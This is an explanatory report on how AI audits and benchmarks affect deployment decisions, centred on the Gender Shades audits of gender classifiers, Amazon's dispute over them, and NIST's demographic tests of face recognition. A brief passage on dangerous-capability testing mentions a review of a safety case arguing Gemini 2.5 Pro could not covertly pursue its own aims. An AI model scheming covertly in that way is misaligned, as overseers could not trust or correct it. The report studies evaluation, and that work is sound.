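# When audit and benchmark findings change decisions to deploy AI

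## What does it mean for a test result to change a deployment decision?

Developers test their own artificial intelligence (AI) systems, government laboratories compare products from rival suppliers, and academics, journalists and campaign groups examine systems already in use. Some of these tests find that a system makes too many mistakes, makes more of them for one group of people than for another, or can do something dangerous. Whoever sells or runs the system must then choose what to do with it. A deployment decision is a choice to release, buy, keep, reconfigure, restrict, pause or withdraw a system.

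In this report, an audit is a test of a system by someone other than the team that built it, who reports the findings to the owner, a regulator or the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, uses the word only for a formal review against standards or procedures, which an organisation may carry out on itself. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, used it for any empirical study that looks for harmful behaviour in a public algorithmic system, and found 62 such studies. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

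Audits often lead to no visible change. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms, consultancies and campaign groups, and looked for their effects. They judged, without measuring a rate, that only a subset led to consequences such as a product recall, a redesign or a ban. The effects of an academic audit are seldom clear when it is published, and the researchers defined effects broadly, counting even press coverage of a neglected harm.

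### From finding to decision

A result changes a decision if a different result would have led to a different decision. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) applies this idea in a small economic model. A firm runs an AI agent whose reliability it cannot observe directly. It can pay people to rate samples of the agent's work and engineers to repair faults. If the firm has no capacity to repair anything, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, the ratings are worth nothing, however accurate they are. They are also worth nothing if repairs are free and unlimited, because the firm will repair everything regardless of the ratings. Ratings have value when the firm can choose which repairs to make but cannot make them all. For example, if the agent has two faults and the firm can afford to repair only one, the firm gains from knowing which is worse.

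Several things have to happen for a test result to lead to a lasting decision. First, someone has to produce a result that applies to the system in question, but public tests often cover a related product instead. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) vendor test continually evaluates face recognition algorithms that developers submit, but some of these are prototypes. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) therefore advised system owners to know their own algorithm and measure it on the images they actually use.

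The result then has to reach someone with authority over the system. According to *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), most evaluation today serves model developers and product teams, and the institutions closest to deployment are not its main audience. A police chief or hospital manager may never see a result that an engineer would recognise as a warning.

That person also needs a reason to act, such as a legal duty, a lawsuit, a worried customer or a bad headline. Birhane and colleagues observed the most visible changes when academic audits publicly named their targets and news outlets, activists and regulators then took up the findings. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that evaluators state beforehand which decisions a result will inform and which outcomes will trigger an action, such as shipping the product or holding it back. Some organisations commission audits but have no reason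 to act on the results. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes "audit-washing", in which powerful interests use audits to create an impression of accountability.

Finally, somebody makes a decision, which may not last. A pause can expire, and a new manager can restore an old setting. The evidence can also go out of date. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews and estimated that a rating of the agent lost most of its usefulness after about five weeks, because the agent's reliability kept changing even when its engineers had logged no change. The estimate is imprecise and rests on a few sudden shifts, but a test result, good or bad, can clearly become outdated when the owner keeps updating the system.

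### What can follow a finding

The possible outcomes run from repair to wider use:

- Repair of the model: the Gender Shades audit of 2018, which tested software that classifies gender from photographs, led to improvements in products on sale, as Birhane and colleagues note.
- Change of a setting: a police force makes its face recognition system stricter, so that it reports fewer possible matches.
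- Pause: the UK Home Office halted an algorithm that sorted visa applications after Foxglove, a non-profit legal group, took up the case.
- Withdrawal: the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset for training image software, took it out of circulation after an audit.
- Ban: the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after finding thousands of false matches, a case that appears in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*.
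- Purchasing rule: a legislature lets police buy only algorithms that reach a set score in NIST's vendor test.
- No action: US Customs and Border Protection answered NIST's 2019 findings on race and sex by defending its use of the technology, as HSToday's *CBP Defends Facial Recognition Use After NIST Report Finds Bias in Technology* recounts.
- Expansion on a good result: London's Metropolitan Police planned fixed cameras for the West End after a six-month pilot in Croydon that led to 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

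Expansion belongs on the list because favourable results are also findings and deserve the same scrutiny as unfavourable ones. The Croydon figure counts arrests among more than 470,000 people who passed the cameras, but does not include how many people the system wrongly flagged.

### How face recognition works

Face recognition software estimates how alike two faces are. It finds the face in an image, turns its features into a list of numbers (a template) and compares that template with another to produce a similarity score. Developers train a neural network on labelled photographs until it can produce a useful template from a face it has not processed before. The score is not a probability, and each developer picks its own scale. According to NIST, some scales run from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 100, so a score of 0.8 in one product has no fixed equivalent in another.

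One-to-one verification compares two images to check whether they show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone or presents a passport. One-to-many search compares one image with a database. Police do this in two main ways. Retrospective facial recognition searches a database of faces using an image taken earlier, for example from CCTV. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. Mistakes in verification and search have different consequences. A phone that fails to recognise its owner is a nuisance that a second attempt usually fixes. A wrong match in a one-to-many search, as NIST warned in 2019, puts someone on a list of candidates for further scrutiny.

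The face-match threshold is the similarity score above which a system reports two faces as a possible match. Two rates describe how a one-to-many system performs at a given threshold:

- The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for a person who is in the database that return that person. NIST usually publishes its complement, the miss rate, so a miss rate of 2% means a TPIR of 98%.
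- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for a person who is not in the database that still return someone above the threshold.

The second of these rates, FPIR, depends heavily on database size. Suppose each comparison of two different people has a probability *p* of a false match, and comparisons are independent. A search of *N* faces then has an FPIR of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a one-in-a-million chance per comparison and a million faces in the database, the FPIR is about 63%. Real comparisons are not independent, but the formula shows why an algorithm that works well for unlocking phones can do badly in a national database.

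To see what the threshold does, suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 searches for people who are in a database and 10,000 for people who are not. In each set, 9,000 searches are for people in group A and 1,000 are for people in group B. The TPIR is the same for both groups.

| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR, group A | FPIR, group B | FPIR, everyone | Correct results, all searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
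| 0.6 | 98% | 1% (90 of 9,000) | 20% (200 of 1,000) | 2.9% | 97.6% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.1% (9 of 9,000) | 5% (50 of 1,000) | 0.6% | 94.7% |

Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 cuts false matches from 290 to 59, but the system misses 800 more of the people it should have found. Whether that is a good trade depends on how the system is used. A police force looking for a murderer may prefer the lower threshold, while a shop that ejects suspected thieves should probably prefer the higher one.

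The last column shows the kind of figure a supplier might advertise. At the lower threshold the system is "97.6% accurate", yet a person in group B who is not in the database has a one-in-five chance of a false match. The figure is still high because group B accounts for only a tenth of the searches. Raising the threshold lowers the accuracy figure, even though it makes false matches less likely for everyone outside the database. It also increases the ratio between the two groups' false match rates from 20 to 50, although both rates fall.

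A demographic differential is a difference in a system's error rate between groups of people, such as by sex, age or ethnicity. NIST prefers the term to "bias", which has several other meanings. Differentials arise in practice because an operator normally sets one threshold for everybody. Pangelinan, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* that groups typically reach the same false match rate at different thresholds, so a single threshold gives them different rates. For this reason, Grother and colleagues asked researchers to publish the rates of both false matches and misses for each group at a fixed threshold. Most reports at the time gave only the misses.

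The choice of denominator can also mislead. A 2026 briefing from POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, gave figures for the Metropolitan Police's live system in 2024–25, at a threshold of 0.6. Of 2,077 alerts, 2,067 were correct, and the false positive rate was 0.0003%. The ten false alerts were about 0.5% of all alerts, so the 0.0003% must be a share of all the faces scanned. Both percentages are correct, so a police force and its critics can each choose the one that supports their case.

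Some investigators use no threshold. The software returns the most similar faces, perhaps 50, and a person decides whether any is the suspect. The FPIR is then 100% by definition, since every search for someone outside the database still produces candidates. Correct identification then depends on the human reviewer's skill, which a test of the algorithm does not measure.

### Recognising a face and classifying it

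Face recognition compares two images to determine whether they show the same person, whereas gender classification software guesses a person's gender from a single photograph. Public debate has often confused the two. The Gender Shades audit reported that one commercial gender classifier was wrong for 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, and the *New York Times* covered it under the headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy". Grother and colleagues objected that such studies "did not evaluate face recognition algorithms" but that people widely cited them as if they had.

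Errors in gender classification do not always carry over to face recognition. Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021), in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, ran both kinds of software on the same photographs. When a classifier got the gender wrong in one of two photographs of different people, the recognition software was less likely to confuse the pair, perhaps because the two faces looked less alike. But the software had more trouble matching photographs of the same person when the classifier had labelled some correctly and others incorrectly. NIST now evaluates the two tasks separately. In 2023 it split the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) and a separate track for face analysis, as NIST's *What's Wrong With This Picture?* explains. A finding about the wrong task can still change a deployment decision, even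 though it is not good evidence for that decision.

### Did the finding cause the decision?

A decision that follows a finding may have had some other cause. The easiest thing to check is timing: the finding must have reached the decision-maker before the decision, and a gap of days is better evidence of influence than a gap of years. Even a short gap proves little if the change was already under way. Zhang and Esposito studied an interviewing agent while engineers made three substantial changes to the live product. Reviewers rated new batches of its recordings roughly every fortnight from March to August 2026. The agent's rated reliability rose by about half a standard deviation, and support tickets about interviews fell relative to tickets about technical problems. The improvement was probably real, but Zhang and Esposito don't credit it to the evaluations because they had no similar agent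 without evaluations for comparison.

A decision-maker's stated reasons are a second source of evidence, but they are not always reliable. A company under criticism may present an upgrade it had already planned as a response to its critics, or may deny that an embarrassing audit influenced it. An internal memo written before the decision that cites a particular error rate is stronger evidence than a press statement issued afterwards.

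A deployment decision may also change because of a lawsuit, a protest, a new law, a budget cut or a better model that was due anyway. Apparent repairs need similar care, because an audit can improve a score on its own test items by more than it improves the product. When Qiu and colleagues ran the Gender Shades photographs through Microsoft's and Amazon's classifiers, both correctly identified the gender of more than 95% of darker-skinned women. But developers had had access to those photographs for some time, and the researchers warned that the companies might in effect have trained on them. On a separate set of photographs, Amazon's accuracy for African-American women was lower, at 92.9%, while Microsoft's remained high, at 96.3%.

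The most informative way to judge whether a finding changed a decision is to compare organizations that had the same finding. NIST's public 2019 report covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers. If every agency that used a poorly performing algorithm had changed course, the report would be a likely cause, but if only the agencies that also faced lawsuits did so, the lawsuits would be a better explanation. Comparing opposite findings also helps. The Metropolitan Police expanded live facial recognition after the encouraging Croydon pilot. But *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported expansion in London even though the city's rail police had spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the system. If use grows after both good and bad results, the results are probably not driving it. Two trials by different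 forces are too few to establish this for London, but they give reason to doubt that the Croydon result was decisive.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Several developers have promised to add safeguards to a model, or hold it back, if it reaches a stated capability threshold, so in principle they decide how to respond before they see the result. These results are harder to interpret than an error rate because a model may be capable of worse behaviour than testers manage to provoke. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Uncertainty can also lead developers to act, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records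 that several released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It is difficult for outsiders to trace such decisions. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. After three months of part-time work, they could not tell whether the company had used the argument in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research.

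## What did the Gender Shades audits change at the companies they named?

The 2018 Gender Shades audit is a standard example of a test that led companies to fix their products. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of bias in image generators, still cites the follow-up audit as evidence that public testing can prompt change. The products improved a lot, but it is less clear how much of that improvement the companies would have made anyway.

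### A benchmark of parliamentarians

Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), noticed that a commercial face-tracking program worked badly for darker-skinned users of an art installation she was building. She tried other products on photographs of herself. Several did not detect a face, and the others got her gender wrong, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*.

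*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) first examined the benchmarks already in use. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. A gender classifier that misclassified all of those women could still have scored 95.6%.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the countries' populations are near opposite ends of the range of human skin tones. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark, or about 271 people. Most sitters faced the camera in good light, which made the portraits fairly easy to classify, so Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

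Three annotators, including the two researchers, labelled each portrait for gender and skin type, and a surgical dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. They rated skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to assess how skin reacts to the sun. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The researchers preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many skin tones. They inferred gender from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. Both the gender labels and the products' answers were binary, and the labels record how other people perceived the parliamentarians.

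In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. All three companies sold their classifiers as online services that developers could build into applications. Google had no public gender classifier to test. The table gives the share of each group whose gender the software got wrong.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
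|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women accounted for 61% to 72% of each product's errors. For women with the darkest skin (type VI), two of the products had error rates of 46.5% and 46.8%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Picture quality was one possible explanation, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and pose and included both skin groups. The pattern held in this subset, where Microsoft's classifier got 23.8% of the darker-skinned women wrong and made no other errors.

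This does not show that skin tone itself caused the software's errors. Buolamwini and Gebru thought that face shape, or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training photographs, might be responsible. Qiu and colleagues report that later work by Muthukumar and colleagues found that skin type alone had little effect and that facial structure and make-up mattered more.

### Private notice, then publicity

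Security researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell the vendor privately, allow time for a fix and then publish. The Gender Shades team followed a similar procedure, which Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, set out as a model for other auditors. They call it coordinated bias disclosure. It went as follows:

1. On 19 December 2017 the team sent the paper to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, with the company names removed.
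2. On 9 February 2018, after 52 days, the *New York Times* reported the findings and named all three companies. The team also released the paper, a video and a website for general readers.
3. On 24 February Buolamwini presented the paper at an academic conference, along with results from a new version of IBM's software.

IBM had released that version the day before, 66 days after the private notice. Microsoft took 189 days and Face++ took 190. Corbett and Vanian (2018), in *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology*, reported that Microsoft made its announcement on Tuesday 26 June, so these counts start from the private notice in December, not the press coverage in February.

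Raji and Buolamwini think naming several competitors together made the audit more effective. Some earlier auditors had kept vendors anonymous, so the public could not press any of them for a fix. Others had named a single company, which could respond without worrying about its rivals. When an audit names three competitors, a fix by one makes the other two look worse, and customers can switch. A ranking of famous companies also attracts more press coverage than a finding about one product.

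The timing fits this account but is weak evidence for it. IBM had a repaired product ready for the conference, and the other two companies followed four months later, within a day of each other. But all three had received private notice and bad publicity, so nobody can separate the effect of competition from that of learning about the fault. Raji and Buolamwini also list the auditors' independence from the companies as a strength of the design. Gebru did the work as a Stanford student but had joined Microsoft Research when the paper appeared.

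### The re-audit of August 2018

On 21 August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the current versions of the three products. They also added Kairos, a small face recognition company whose chief executive had responded publicly to Gender Shades, and Amazon, whose Rekognition service police were already using. They defined the error rate for a group as the number of people the software misgendered, divided by the number for whom it gave an answer. This leaves out faces the software failed to detect, so a product that often missed dark-skinned faces would look better than it was.

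In the table, the gap is the difference in percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates.

| Product | Error, darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error, darker-skinned women, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 22.5 |
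| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 31.4 |

Microsoft's classifier now got about four of the 271 darker-skinned women wrong, down from about 56. IBM's still got about 46 wrong, and Amazon's got about 85 wrong. With a sample this size, chance could move Amazon's error rate by five or six percentage points in either direction, far less than the gap between its rate and Microsoft's.

IBM had promised more, a nearly tenfold improvement for darker-skinned women, in a *New York Times* story that Business Standard (2018) republished. Its own test on a recreated version of the benchmark then gave an error rate of 3.46%, down from the original 34.7%. Raji and Buolamwini, who had counted every answer, found that IBM had counted only those its software gave with at least 99% confidence. Excluding low-confidence answers usually lowers the reported error rate, and here those answers were often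 for darker-skinned women, the group for which IBM's original classifier had been least confident.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the re-audit as soon as it appeared in January 2019. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, called the paper misleading. He objected that the researchers had tested the wrong task, had not stated a confidence setting and had used an old version of Rekognition.

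Wood pointed out that police used Rekognition to match faces, and that the auditors had tested only its gender classifier. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made the same complaint about the press in its *Note to Press* (2019). According to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, Buolamwini replied that any system that analyses faces needs checking for harmful bias, and that police can use gender classification to narrow a search. At least 25 AI researchers, including a recent Turing Award winner, signed a letter asking Amazon to stop selling the technology to police, according to Metz and Singer's *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology*. The signatories argued that bias in gender classification was a reason to worry about face matching.

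Amazon was right that a 31% error rate in guessing gender doesn't establish how often Rekognition matched the wrong person. But Amazon also sold the gender classifier, and its objection didn't show that the classifier worked. The signatories' worry was also a good reason to test the matching feature, and NIST's 2019 report found that error rates differed across demographic groups for many companies' face recognition algorithms.

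The dispute over confidence thresholds is more evenly balanced. Wood said that results could not be interpreted without a threshold and that Amazon recommended 99% to police. IBM's two error rates suggest how much the choice of threshold can matter. Buolamwini answered that software can give wrong answers with high confidence, and that people often leave a product on its default settings. A good example is the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, a Rekognition customer, which told a reporter that it neither set nor used a confidence threshold. Wood's argument was also incomplete, because the 99% recommendation was for matching faces and did not cover the gender classifier. The auditors should have reported results at several thresholds, but their figures fairly described the answers a developer would get without setting one.

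Amazon had updated Rekognition in November 2018, between the test and its publication. Wood said the new version, tested on more than 12,000 images, showed no significant difference in gender classification across six ethnic groups. Buolamwini replied that customers may keep using an older version and asked how many had moved to the new one. She also noted that Amazon had not described its test images well enough for anyone to judge the result.

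Amazon was probably right that the published figure was out of date. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Rekognition in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities and found that its gender classifier had a gap of only 0.5 points between the best- and worst-served groups. Wood's stronger statement about equal accuracy had less support. On the police mugshots that Qiu and colleagues used in 2021, Amazon's classifier was still 6.6 points less accurate for African-American women than for white men. Neither result contradicts the published figure, which measured the software as it was in August 2018.

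Amazon may also have been responding to the auditors while disputing their work. O'Brien (2019), in *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*, reported that Buolamwini emailed Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in the summer of 2018, months before the November update. Wood presented that update as part of Amazon's regular improvements, and no public document establishes whether Amazon made it in response to the auditors.

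### Did the audit cause the repairs?

Gender Shades took its "before" measurement in April and May 2017, but the companies heard about it only in December. Any improvement they made in those seven months would appear in the re-audit as if it had come after they heard the findings.

The timing at IBM is a serious problem for the causal claim. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News in February 2018 that his team had been working on the new model for "roughly eight to nine months", which puts the start in about May or June 2017, half a year before IBM received the paper. Puri said the model was not specifically a response to the audit, although IBM had chosen to address Buolamwini's questions and test the model on her benchmark. He later told O'Brien that he had answered her email "pretty much right away" and that the contact had helped shape a new IBM database of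 a million faces. The audit cannot have started IBM's repair, but it may have affected the release date and how IBM checked the result.

The evidence that the audit influenced the company is stronger for Microsoft, though Microsoft too said in February 2018 that it had "already taken steps" to improve accuracy. Its June announcement of a new classifier linked to the Gender Shades project and described work aimed at the fault the auditors had found. Its engineers had expanded the training and test data, begun collecting more photographs with skin tone, gender and age in mind, and improved the classifier itself. The audit very likely at least raised the priority of this work. Megvii said very little in English, so its reasons are unknown.

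Raji and Buolamwini also rely on the contrast with Amazon and Kairos, whose error rates in August 2018 resembled those of the named companies a year earlier. This comparison is weak because the researchers picked only two companies, both for particular reasons, and nobody had tested either in 2017. Both could have improved as much as Microsoft from a worse starting point, and Raji and Buolamwini accept that they can't draw conclusions about how fast either improved. Kairos had publicly engaged with Gender Shades, so it too had been exposed to the findings. Its high error rate might mean that reading about a rival's fault motivates a company less than being named, or only that a small company needs longer to retrain a model.

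The celebrity test of October 2019 provides better evidence because it included Clarifai, a company whose gender classifier no one had publicly audited. Clarifai's gap on gender was 19.1 points, compared with 0.25 at Microsoft and 0.5 at Amazon. On guessing age, which no public audit had covered, Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of about 29 points, while Clarifai's was 11. If Microsoft and Amazon had better engineers or more data, they would probably lead on both tasks. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the tasks on which auditors have embarrassed them.

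That reading is somewhat uncertain because there are again no earlier measurements, and age is harder to guess. Clarifai's age estimates were within eight years of the true age only 55% of the time, and a classifier that does badly for everyone has less room for a gap between groups. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the companies had used the audit to choose what to fix.

General progress in the field could also explain the improvement. In 2021, Qiu and colleagues trained their own gender classifier on more than 466,000 images from public collections. On the Gender Shades portraits, it correctly classified 99.7% of lighter-skinned men but only 80.4% of darker-skinned women, much like the commercial products of 2017. So better methods had not closed the gap by themselves. An academic team has fewer resources than Microsoft, but the result suggests that closing the gap required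 deliberate work.

### Better on the test, or better in use?

Qiu and colleagues raised the concern that companies might have trained later versions on the test portraits, and the same concern applies to the re-audit. Raji and Buolamwini said they had not shared the benchmark publicly or with any company before the re-audit. Yet a note on the first page of the 2018 paper invited readers to download it, and the portraits came from public parliamentary websites. IBM had also recreated the benchmark for its own test. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged that the companies might have fitted their models too closely to these faces.

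For Microsoft this was not the main explanation. Its classifier also did well on the celebrity photographs and the mugshots, so the improvement extended beyond one set of portraits. Those results come from one to three years after the repair and cannot show exactly when the improvement happened. There is less evidence about IBM and Face++, which neither test covered.

All of this concerns one narrow task, classifying gender from faces. When Raji and Buolamwini revised their paper in 2022, they warned that audits like theirs can lead companies to improve only for the groups, tasks and products that an auditor has chosen. In 2020, Raji and colleagues had questioned whether gender classification was worth repairing at all, because it can harm transgender and non-binary people even when it works as designed. Microsoft later announced that it would retire face-based gender classification in 2023,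 according to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, a page from the Algorithmic Justice League, the campaign group that Buolamwini founded.

IBM's repair also raised a problem of consent. The company built its million-face database, Diversity in Faces, from photographs on Flickr. The photographers had allowed others to reuse their pictures, but neither they nor the people shown had agreed to the pictures being used in face recognition research.

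### Who could still buy the software

The new versions came with no new limits on customers. Microsoft announced its fix while facing criticism for a deal that let US Immigration and Customs Enforcement use its cloud service for facial recognition. Fox News' *Microsoft tweaks facial-recognition tech to combat bias* (2018) noted that the announcement addressed misclassification but not the worries about surveillance. Early in 2019, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, acknowledged that police use carried risks but said refusing to license the technology to any government agency would go too far.

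The auditors wanted companies to do more than improve accuracy. In late 2018 the Algorithmic Justice League and a Georgetown University research centre launched the Safe Face Pledge, which asked companies to commit to preventing abuse of the technology as well as reducing bias. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that very few vendors had signed and many well-known ones had declined. She said that Amazon and IBM were still supplying face recognition to police and government agencies with no required oversight, and she asked Congress for a moratorium on police use.

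Amazon's police customers saw no reason to stop either. An analyst at the Washington County Sheriff's Office, which searched about 350,000 mugshots with Rekognition, told O'Brien that bias in the software did not affect the office's decisions because a person always made the final choice. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM did not announce general halts in facial recognition sales to police until June 2020, during the protests after George Floyd's murder.

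## What did NIST's vendor tests find, and who acted on them?

Amazon had objected that the Gender Shades re-audit tested gender classification, while its police customers used Rekognition to match faces. NIST had been testing face matching for about 20 years by then. In December 2019 it published the first study of how errors in one-to-many searches differ between demographic groups. Campaigners cited the study as a reason to halt government use of face recognition, and the industry cited it as evidence that the best products work equally well for all demographic groups.

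### How the vendor test works

Developers, usually companies but sometimes universities, voluntarily submit algorithms to NIST, which runs them on photographs from government files that it does not release. NIST tests each algorithm as submitted and does not invite developers to retrain it on the test images. Keeping the photographs private avoids a weakness of the Gender Shades benchmark, whose portraits came from public websites, so developers could train on them.

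Amazon did not submit Rekognition to NIST's vendor test, so the test could not settle the argument over that product. According to Privacy SOS, a site to which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts contributes, Amazon said that nobody could download Rekognition for testing outside Amazon's cloud. Microsoft, Toshiba and many others had packaged their software for NIST.

NIST publishes the results under each developer's name. Its one-to-many leaderboard has several tables for different uses. One ranks algorithms without a threshold, by how well they put the right person at the top of a list, which suits police investigations where someone reviews the candidates. Another gives accuracy at a high threshold, which suits automated uses such as boarding an aircraft. Because rankings can differ between tables, a vendor's claim that NIST ranked it first means little unless the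 vendor names the table.

NIST's vendor tests have no pass mark, although Virginia's legislature later used NIST scores to set its own. NIST does not recommend products or advise agencies on whether to use them. Grother and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had formally specified how large a difference in performance between demographic groups was tolerable in any use of biometrics (the automated recognition of people by their faces, fingerprints or other traits).

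The test also covers only one part of a working system. The 2019 study used no images from video surveillance or the internet and did not examine the effect of cameras. It also did not test the people who review the software's suggestions and decide what to do. A police force that searches with a blurred CCTV still, or arrests someone without checking an alibi, can make serious mistakes even with a top-ranked algorithm.

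### The 2019 study

NIST ran the 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. It used four sets of photographs, made up of police mugshots, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs and border-crossing pictures, which were of lower quality than the rest. Only the mugshots had labels for race. NIST used country of birth instead for the other sets, and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

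False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually varied by a factor of less than three. In the application portraits, people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the highest false positive rates, and Eastern Europeans had the lowest. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates, and rates were also elevated for African Americans and Asians. With most algorithms, women had two to five times as many false positives as men. Rates were also higher for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults.

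Some algorithms from China reversed part of this pattern, with low false positive rates for East Asian faces. Grother therefore thought more diverse training photographs might reduce the gaps, but the study did not investigate causes.

The differences in miss rates between groups depended on the type of photograph. Black and white people had the lowest miss rates in the mugshots, which police take with a standardised set-up. In the border pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher miss rates than others.

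Most of these figures come from one-to-one comparisons. For one-to-many search, NIST used a single FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots and found higher false positive rates for African American women. But some developers' search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups. NIST named Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks as having stable false positive rates. According to NIST, the fairest search algorithms were also among the most accurate.

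### Two readings of one study

Lauren Chambers, a technology fellow at the ACLU of Massachusetts, argued on Privacy SOS that legislatures should pause government use of the technology. She wrote that most of the algorithms made between 10 and 100 times as many false matches for Black women as for white men, even with good photographs, and that the gaps would be wider with surveillance footage.

In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* (2020), Parker made the opposite case for the Security Industry Association, a trade body, stressing that error rates were low in absolute terms. On the mugshots, only four of 116 one-to-one algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any race or sex. In one of his examples, the false match rate was 0.025% for Black men. The rate for Black women was ten times that for white men, but still only 0.1%.

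So Parker and Chambers agreed about the size of the gap in this example. One in a thousand is low for unlocking a phone, but errors accumulate in a search, which makes many more comparisons. Suppose an agency used the same algorithm, at the same threshold, to search a database of 1,000 people of the same race and sex as the person in the photograph. If the comparisons were independent, a Black woman who was not in the database would have a 63% chance of matching someone, compared with about 10% for a white man. An agency would normally raise the threshold for a search like this, which would lower both figures.

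Parker's best evidence was that NIST found no detectable differential in one group of search algorithms. This contradicts Chambers's statement that face recognition algorithms "across the board" were not ready for use, and undermines any claim that the technology must be biased. Parker added that current suppliers to the FBI and to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) were among the six developers NIST had named. This is weaker evidence about the systems those agencies were running, because an agency may use an older or otherwise different version of the algorithm its supplier submitted to NIST.

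Parker also questioned some of the largest gaps between countries. One of the most accurate one-to-one algorithms had a false match rate of about 1% for people born in Somalia but 0.07% for those born in neighbouring Ethiopia. He reasoned that wrong labels or differences in how officials took the photographs might explain part of the gap. This is a fair objection to the Somali figure, but it does not explain the higher rates for African Americans in the mugshots, where NIST had labels for race.

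On police investigations, Parker quoted NIST's remark that "false positive differentials from the algorithm are immaterial" when the software always returns a fixed number of candidates. But the outcome then depends on the human reviewer, and Grother and colleagues cited evidence that people are often poor at the task and vary widely in skill. Parker relied instead on an earlier NIST finding that trained reviewers and software do best together, but that finding does not show how well an ordinary police reviewer performs. He also said there had been no example of the technology contributing to a mistaken arrest in more than a decade of use by American police. The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, which came to light in 2020, contradicted that claim.

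Chambers's prediction about surveillance footage was plausible, but NIST had not tested it. The border pictures partly support it, since lower quality came with more misses and a different pattern between groups, but they do not show what happens to false matches in CCTV images.

### Who used the results?

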